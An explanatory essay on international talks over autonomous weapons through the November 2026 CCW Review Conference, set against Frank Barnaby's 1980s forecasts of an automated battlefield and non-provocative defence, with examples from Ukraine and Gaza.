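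At a preparatory meeting the following week, delegates explained how the report treats human control. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of that meeting, in den Bosch said that the elements require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law. Italy's delegate added that people may exercise them "directly or indirectly". Control is thus a means of obeying the law of war, and an officer can exercise at least some of it by setting limits before launch.

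The practical measures are fairly close to what Article 36 had proposed in 2013. States should operate the weapons under a responsible human chain of command and suitably limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. Where feasible, they should be able to switch a weapon off. They should also guard against biased data and operators who defer too readily to the machine, and keep responsibility with people. But the Group did not adopt Article 36's central demand, a human judgement about each attack. Russia's delegate said that states should decide the specific forms of control for themselves.

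Several states thought the text had become much weaker at the end. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs were missing. Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of guidance on how to apply human control in practice. The July draft had prohibited using these weapons where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. 日本時事新聞 reports that the ICRC later noted that a ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was left out of the final document. The ban on targeting people was already missing from the July draft.

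France was more positive, and told the preparatory meeting that the report contained clear prohibitions and confirmed the two-tier approach. The ICRC thought the Group had failed to agree on the substance of prohibitions or restrictions, and had only reaffirmed general principles of the law of war. Both descriptions can be true, because a text can list prohibitions without banning anything that was previously legal.

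### Is existing law enough?

Russia told the preparatory meeting that the law of war already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It also thought autonomous weapons could greatly help compliance with that law. In a paper of 4 November 2026, the United States likewise argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians. It preferred a non-binding instrument because states could put it into practice immediately and revise it as technology changed.

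These arguments have some force. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, so a commander who releases a machine without being able to direct it at military targets is breaking the law. A protocol would also bind only the states that joined it. If the United States, Russia and China stayed out, the members would accept limits that did not apply to some of the largest armies.

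Supporters of new law reply that existing law is too general. It does not specify how predictable a weapon must be or how long it may search, and Austria warned that governments were likely to interpret these gaps in many different ways. A clear ban is also easier to apply, because an inspector or a court can more easily establish whether a weapon has a human target profile than whether a commander's expectations about it were reasonable.

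The argument from existing law is strongest for unpredictable weapons, where a ban would mostly make an existing duty more precise. It is much less convincing for weapons that target people, because no general rule forbids a machine from selecting and killing an enemy soldier if it does so accurately. Whether to allow this is a new political and moral choice. A better guidance system could provide many of the possible benefits to civilians while a person still chose the target.

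### The Seventh Review Conference, November 2026

The main proposals differed on the legal form of the result and on how much time the Group should have. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the relevant committee, had circulated a compromise on 23 October, which is described in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

| Proposal or decision | What the Group would write | Deadline | Formal meetings |
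|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted on 21 November | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

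European states took different positions. Austria, Belgium and Ireland wanted a protocol within a year. Switzerland also wanted a legally binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments. France said in September that the new mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, though it would work towards whatever could win consensus. Italy called the agreed elements a foundation for negotiating a future instrument. Britain was more cautious, asking for a mandate that would "command broad support" and keep the work within the CCW.

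The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, called for urgent work on a binding instrument. India wanted the Group to keep discussing the issue and feared that new rules would stigmatise the technology. China asked only for a mandate acceptable to everyone.

The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. Members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. The decisive talks took place behind closed doors, and the fullest account of them is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* by Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty. A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week, but by Thursday evening its main provisions were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark text still in dispute.

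The majority then gave way in stages. On Friday the proposal was for a "framework protocol", a term that puzzled delegates because the CCW is already a framework. This became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that was presumed to be a protocol, and then an instrument with the same provisions but no such presumption. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still contained a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

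Under the final decision, the Group is to specify how the law of war applies to these weapons, consider measures to help states follow it, and examine whether the law needs to be codified and developed. It will then recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. The conference also endorsed the elements agreed in September. The Group next meets from 1 to 5 March 2027 and reports in 2028.

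The conference's chair, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said further work would have to settle which weapons states could ban and which they should regulate, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). So the two-tier approach is still under discussion, although the mandate doesn't mention it.

Switzerland's foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward in a release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they had sought. This is somewhat too strong for the United States, which had asked for five years and an explicitly non-binding text. The Group has also moved from listing elements to writing an instrument. But either country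 can still block a binding protocol in 2028, and the majority gained no new way to overcome an objection.

Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. Governments have done this before, with the treaties banning anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), but the United States and Russia joined neither.

### Why 98 states and 163 states are both correct

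At the midpoint of the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots announced its own count of states that had declared support for binding law, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The conference never voted on the question because it worked by consensus.

The 163 comes from a vote on 29 October 2026 in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and in which all UN members can vote. The committee approved a draft resolution calling on CCW members to start negotiating an instrument. Five states voted against (the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus) and nine abstained, including China. A government could vote for the resolution without promising to support or join a binding protocol, so the difference between the two figures does not mean that 65 states changed their minds in three weeks. The 98 is the better guide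 to support for a treaty, because the 163 shows only how widely states want the talks to move forward.

### Barnaby's concerns and the draft rules

The elements agreed in September deal most directly with Barnaby's question about telling combatants from noncombatants. They reaffirm the rule of distinction, and under them states should limit targets, area and time. They deal only partly with his prospect of war without direct human intervention. People must remain in command, but a weapon may still choose its own targets within the limits they set.

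The elements leave unanswered Barnaby's question about machines that kill "without regret". The ICRC's proposed ban on using autonomous weapons to target people would come closest to answering it, but such a weapon could still lawfully destroy a tank with its crew inside.

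## Where did Barnaby's aims and predictions differ from what followed?

The UN talks concern a type of weapon, whereas Barnaby wanted to change what whole armies could do. Publishers Weekly reports that he argued for a "conventional non-provocative defensive deterrence", which he thought made far more sense than the superpowers' preoccupation with offensive warfare. This defence needed good sensors and guided missiles, some of the same technology as the automated battlefield he was warning about.

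### A defence that could not invade

Non-provocative defence was a response to a problem with NATO's nuclear strategy. In *Non-Nuclear, Non-Provocative Defence for Europe*, Barnaby and Boeker (1988) started from the conventional wisdom that the Warsaw Pact would probably defeat NATO within weeks unless NATO used battlefield nuclear weapons. They quoted General Bernard Rogers, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, telling the Dutch parliament in 1983 that the alliance could not sustain a long conventional war and would have to "escalate fairly quickly". Some of those weapons might have exploded in West Germany and killed many of the civilians NATO was defending, so Barnaby and Boeker thought the threat to use them was not credible. The two had published the paper "Defence without Offence" in 1982, four years before *The Automated Battlefield*.

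Their alternative was a conventional force that could stop an invasion but not carry one out. Buzan (1987) explains in *Non-Provocative Defence* that supporters of the idea saw the main danger in offensive weapons and the fear they cause, not in weapons as such. They also rejected the view that two offensive forces could keep the peace by paralysing each other.

The aim is for countries A and B both to be secure, which they are when each one's defence (D) is stronger than the other's offence (O), or D(A) > O(B) and D(B) > O(A). Suppose each has a defence of 6 and an offence of 4. If A raises its offence to 7, B is no longer safe and will probably arm in reply, even if A only wanted to be able to counterattack. If A raises its defence to 9 instead, B is as safe as before.

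Supporters designed several forces of this kind, mostly for West Germany. Horst Afheldt, who did more than anyone to start the idea, wanted small units spread evenly across the country, where they would neither threaten a neighbour nor offer a target worth a nuclear strike. The German Study Group on Alternative Security Policy (SAS) added tanks and other mobile troops to a fixed network of defenders. These troops would depend so heavily on the network that they could move quickly inside it but hardly at all beyond the border. Another design, a "fire barrier" along the frontier, would have relied largely on automated fire, making it very close to an automated battlefield.

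The table of contents of Barnaby's *The role and control of weapons in the 1990's* (1992) suggests how he connected the two subjects. A chapter on new military technologies covers reconnaissance, weapon guidance, new conventional warheads and computerised command systems, all of which the bookseller's description of his 1986 book also lists. The chapter then covers the vulnerability of tanks, anti-tank missiles and, finally, "Non-offensive defence", another name for the same idea. He apparently thought the new technology made such a defence practical, because a country that could destroy tanks with missiles would need fewer tanks of its own. The headings do not show whether he wanted a person to approve each shot.

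### The main objection

The obvious objection is that an invader can use the same equipment. Anti-tank missiles can protect an advancing column from counterattack, and a sensor that finds invaders can also find defenders. Supporters of non-provocative defence largely accepted this. They said that no weapon is defensive in itself, so one has to judge the whole force. An army with plenty of missiles still cannot take and hold a neighbour's territory if it has no long-range transport, river-crossing equipment or way to move under fire. One proposal was to deliberately leave out just one or two of these components.

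This is a good reply about invasion but a weaker one about bombardment, because a country with long-range missiles can do enormous damage without occupying anything, and some supporters would have allowed such missiles. A large country also needs to move troops long distances within its own borders, which gives it some ability to invade a small neighbour. And an army that cannot attack cannot easily recover lost land, since the occupier can dig in and gain many of a defender's advantages.

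Barnaby and ter Borg (1986) gave the military argument some space in *Dialogue on the Military Effectiveness of Non-provocative Defence*, where they printed an exchange between Charles Dick and Lutz Unterseher about whether the SAS design would work.

The idea had more political success than one might expect. The Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed it in 1986 and 1987 and announced unilateral cuts to its forces in 1988. A 1990 treaty then reduced the tanks, artillery and aircraft that either side would have needed for a surprise attack in Europe. But the eastern bloc was collapsing at the same time, and most Europeans soon lost interest in defending themselves against it.

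### Offensive and defensive robots

The distinction between offence and defence returned when academics began discussing armed robots. A 2009 journal article on regulating them argued that an outright ban would probably fail and might not be desirable. It favoured banning particular offensive automatic weapons and making special provisions for defensive ones. Its notes cite eight pages of *The Automated Battlefield*, directly before a work on non-offensive defence. So at least one contributor to the later debate had consulted Barnaby's book, although the citation does not show that the proposal came from him.

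In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Future of War*, published by E-International Relations, the security scholar Armin Krishnan explained the appeal of this distinction between defensive and offensive weapons. Automated defences cannot roam, recognise only a narrow set of targets, and need someone to switch them on and reload them. They also tend to guard places with few civilians, such as the high seas or a closed border, whereas an offensive weapon could search for targets where people live.

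These are sensible reasons for treating the two differently, but the 2009 proposal classified individual weapons as offensive or defensive, whereas Barnaby's allies had insisted that only whole forces could be classified that way. Their objection applies to robots too. A gun that shoots down missiles is defensive on a ship in harbour, but it also protects a ship on its way to bombard a coast.

Under its two-tier approach, the Red Cross judges a weapon by its predictability and its targets, regardless of whether it is used for offence or defence. It would prohibit a border sentry gun that fired at people by itself, even though the gun is defensive. A missile that searches for enemy warships might be permissible even as part of an attack.

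### What was in use by 2016

The 20 to 30 years in Barnaby's prediction ended in 2016 without a fully automated war, but by then armies were using many machines that made some of the decisions. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Work (2021) classes a weapon as semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if a person chose the target, or a specific group of targets, before activating it. The table applies this test to American systems, drawing mostly on Work's history.

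| System | Status | What a person decided | What the machine decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator and Reaper aircraft | In wide use | The target and when to fire | Parts of the flight and the search |
| CBU-105 bomb | Used in Iraq in 2003 | Which group of vehicles to attack | Which vehicle each of 40 small warheads hit |
| Patriot and Aegis air defences, in automatic mode | In service since the 1980s | When to switch on, and whether to override | Which incoming aircraft or missiles to engage |
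| CAPTOR sea mine | Fielded in 1979 | Where to lay it and when to activate it | Which submarine to attack |
| Tomahawk anti-ship missile | Fielded in the early 1980s, later retired without combat use | The direction and estimated distance of a ship | Where to search if the ship had moved, and what to hit |
| LOCAAS loitering weapon | Tested but never fielded | The area to search | Which missile launcher to attack |

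The most autonomous weapons that the United States fielded are at least as old as Barnaby's book, and they operated in unusually simple surroundings. CAPTOR used sound to target only submarines, not surface ships, and lay in deep water where there was nothing civilian to hit. Such conditions would be hard to find on a land battlefield.

LOCAAS is the best evidence of how far the technology had come. It could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for mobile missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon worried that it would attack the wrong targets, especially in longer or wider searches. A data link to an operator would have helped, but it would have cost more and given an enemy something to disrupt. So both officials' caution and the limits of the technology held back autonomous weapons. This supports Barnaby's forecast a little, since it was about what the technology would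 be able to do, but searching for missile launchers is a very small part of fighting a war.

Other countries also had loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they strike. Israel began exporting one, the Harpy, in the 1990s. A person chooses the area, and when a radar station there switches on, the Harpy selects it as a target and dives at it. Azerbaijan used a later Israeli model, the Harop, in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016. An operator can watch through the Harop's camera and pick the target, so the Harop is closer to a remotely piloted vehicle than the Harpy is.

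More ambitious systems were being developed. *Robo Wars*, a policy paper from the Oxford Martin School, suggested that the Taranis stealth aircraft and a Samsung sentry robot might lead to weapons that attacked without further human intervention. BAE Systems, which made Taranis, said that any use of weapons would always need a human in the loop, but the paper noted that the company had yet to clarify at what stage the human would be involved. Krishnan judged in about 2013 that the technology of the time was not capable of offensive roles.

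Barnaby correctly predicted many of the components but was wrong about the scale. In 2025, Bächle and Bareis still described weapons completely beyond human control as largely "a conceptual possibility". They also noted that states classify most of this work, so more may exist than is publicly known.

Westmoreland had made the same mistake about timing. According to the 2009 article, robots could largely replace human soldiers in one or two decades, between 2019 and 2029. Russia and Ukraine have used more drones in their war than were used in any earlier one, but both armies have still needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers.

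### Self-guiding drones and software that proposes targets

The operator of a typical small attack drone in Ukraine steers it remotely through a camera until it hits something, but jamming often cuts the radio link during the last part of the flight. By 2025 both sides had fitted some drones with software to deal with this. The operator finds a vehicle, decides to attack it and marks it on the screen. The software then follows the vehicle's image and steers the drone into it, even if the link fails.

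The person has decided what to attack, and the machine controls only the approach. Under Work's test this is a semi-autonomous weapon. Weapons have worked this way since at least May 1943, when the United States first used a torpedo that homed in on the sound of German submarines. Once the drone's link is lost, though, nobody can call off the attack if the crew climbs out to surrender, a risk that a piloted drone does not bring. If the software also looked for a new target after losing the first one, it would be choosing what to attack, and the drone would be an autonomous weapon.

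Some software only proposes targets. It searches drone footage, intercepted calls or other records for people or places that fit a pattern. A person then approves or rejects each proposal, and someone attacks with an ordinary weapon. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told journalists about a system called Lavender, which marked men in Gaza as suspected militants. Some said they had spent only about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack. Israel's military denied using a machine to identify militants, and said analysts had to check each target independently.

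A person makes the final decision, so such software is not an autonomous weapon, but it may influence who dies more than the drone's guidance does. The drone's operator has at least seen the vehicle and chosen it, whereas an officer approving a long list may know little about a person on it beyond what the computer supplied. Armies are aware of the problem, and the Australian Army Journal (2026) published an article on whether such systems improve ethical choices on the battlefield.

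### Have cheap drones favoured the defender?

Supporters of non-provocative defence had expected microelectronics to help defenders more than attackers. They argued that a defender could replace many tanks and aircraft with small guided weapons, while an invader would still need tanks and aircraft to advance.

The fighting in Ukraine partly bears this out. A British specialist quoted in Defence Blog's *British expert* says a tank now costs close to €20 million and a €3,000 drone can destroy it. Even if only one drone in 50 succeeded, destroying a tank would take €150,000 worth of drones, less than 1% of the tank's price. European Security & Defence (2024) reports that strong air defences on both sides also greatly limited the use of crewed aircraft. The war became a slow war of attrition that used large quantities of artillery ammunition, drones and loitering munitions.

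But the same weapons have helped Russia hold the land it has taken. Recovering lost territory has long been difficult, and drones have probably made it harder. The British specialist also says that the tank is not obsolete and that armoured vehicles still protect their crews and remain useful.

At longer range, costs favour the attacker. Bruegel, a research institute in Brussels, points out that drones and missiles are far cheaper than the defences that stop them. For defenders, the supply of interceptors is an even bigger problem. The United States used roughly a quarter of its stock of THAAD interceptors in the 2025 Twelve-Day War between Israel and Iran, and replacing them will take years. Bruegel expects that once the war in Ukraine ends, Russia could build up more drones and missiles than Europe's air defences could intercept.

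Cheap drones therefore seem to help any army holding ground, whether or not it started the war, and anyone who wants to bombard a distant city. Only the first effect supports the theory, and only until an invader has taken some territory.

The war has also revived interest in the old designs. In a study of Ukraine's future security, Unterseher (2024) called a debate on alternative forms of conventional defence overdue. He is from the SAS group, whose design he had defended in Barnaby's book. RealClearWorld's *Europe’s New Lines of Defense Are Not Maginot 2.0* (2025) describes the Baltic states' defence line, Poland's East Shield and the European Union's proposed "drone wall" as part of the largest defensive build-up on the continent since the Cold War. These projects resemble the fire barrier of the 1980s, but the countries behind them are keeping their tanks and strike aircraft, whereas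 Barnaby would have wanted them to give up much of their ability to attack.

### What had changed since the 1980s

Barnaby was writing about two large alliances facing each other across Germany. Much of the later debate grew out of wars against insurgents, who often had no tanks or uniforms. A sensor that can recognise a tank is much less useful in those wars than in a war between the alliances, where it would be a great help.

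The software has changed too. The older American weapons in Work's history compare what their sensors detect with a library of approved targets, and do not attack if nothing matches. Engineers can inspect that library. A system built with machine learning forms its own patterns from examples, so it has no such list to check. According to the bookseller's description, Barnaby expected missiles to become more intelligent, but few people in the 1980s could have foreseen this problem.

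The parts have also become much easier to buy. Barnaby knew that the same chips served civilian and military purposes, since the report that contained his 1982 chapter covered both. But his 1992 book discusses the spread of weapons mainly in terms of arms producers, importers and exporters. Governments can try to control the missile trade, but hobby drones and phone components are much harder to control because anyone can order them.

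Barnaby's 1992 book has sections on nuclear and chemical terrorism, so he took non-state attackers seriously. Its headings do not mention terrorists with drones or guided missiles, though the chapters may. Hezbollah was flying a drone by 2004, and Islamic State dropped grenades from commercial quadcopters during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. Islamic State needed no nuclear or chemical materials for these attacks, and it did not need advanced AI because the quadcopters were remotely piloted.

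The human role has changed in a way that does not fit Barnaby's forecast well. When software proposes targets, people still approve them, but their approval can become a formality. An officer who accepts a computer's suggestion after 20 seconds has still intervened directly in the attack, so a war fought entirely this way would not be the automated war Barnaby predicted.
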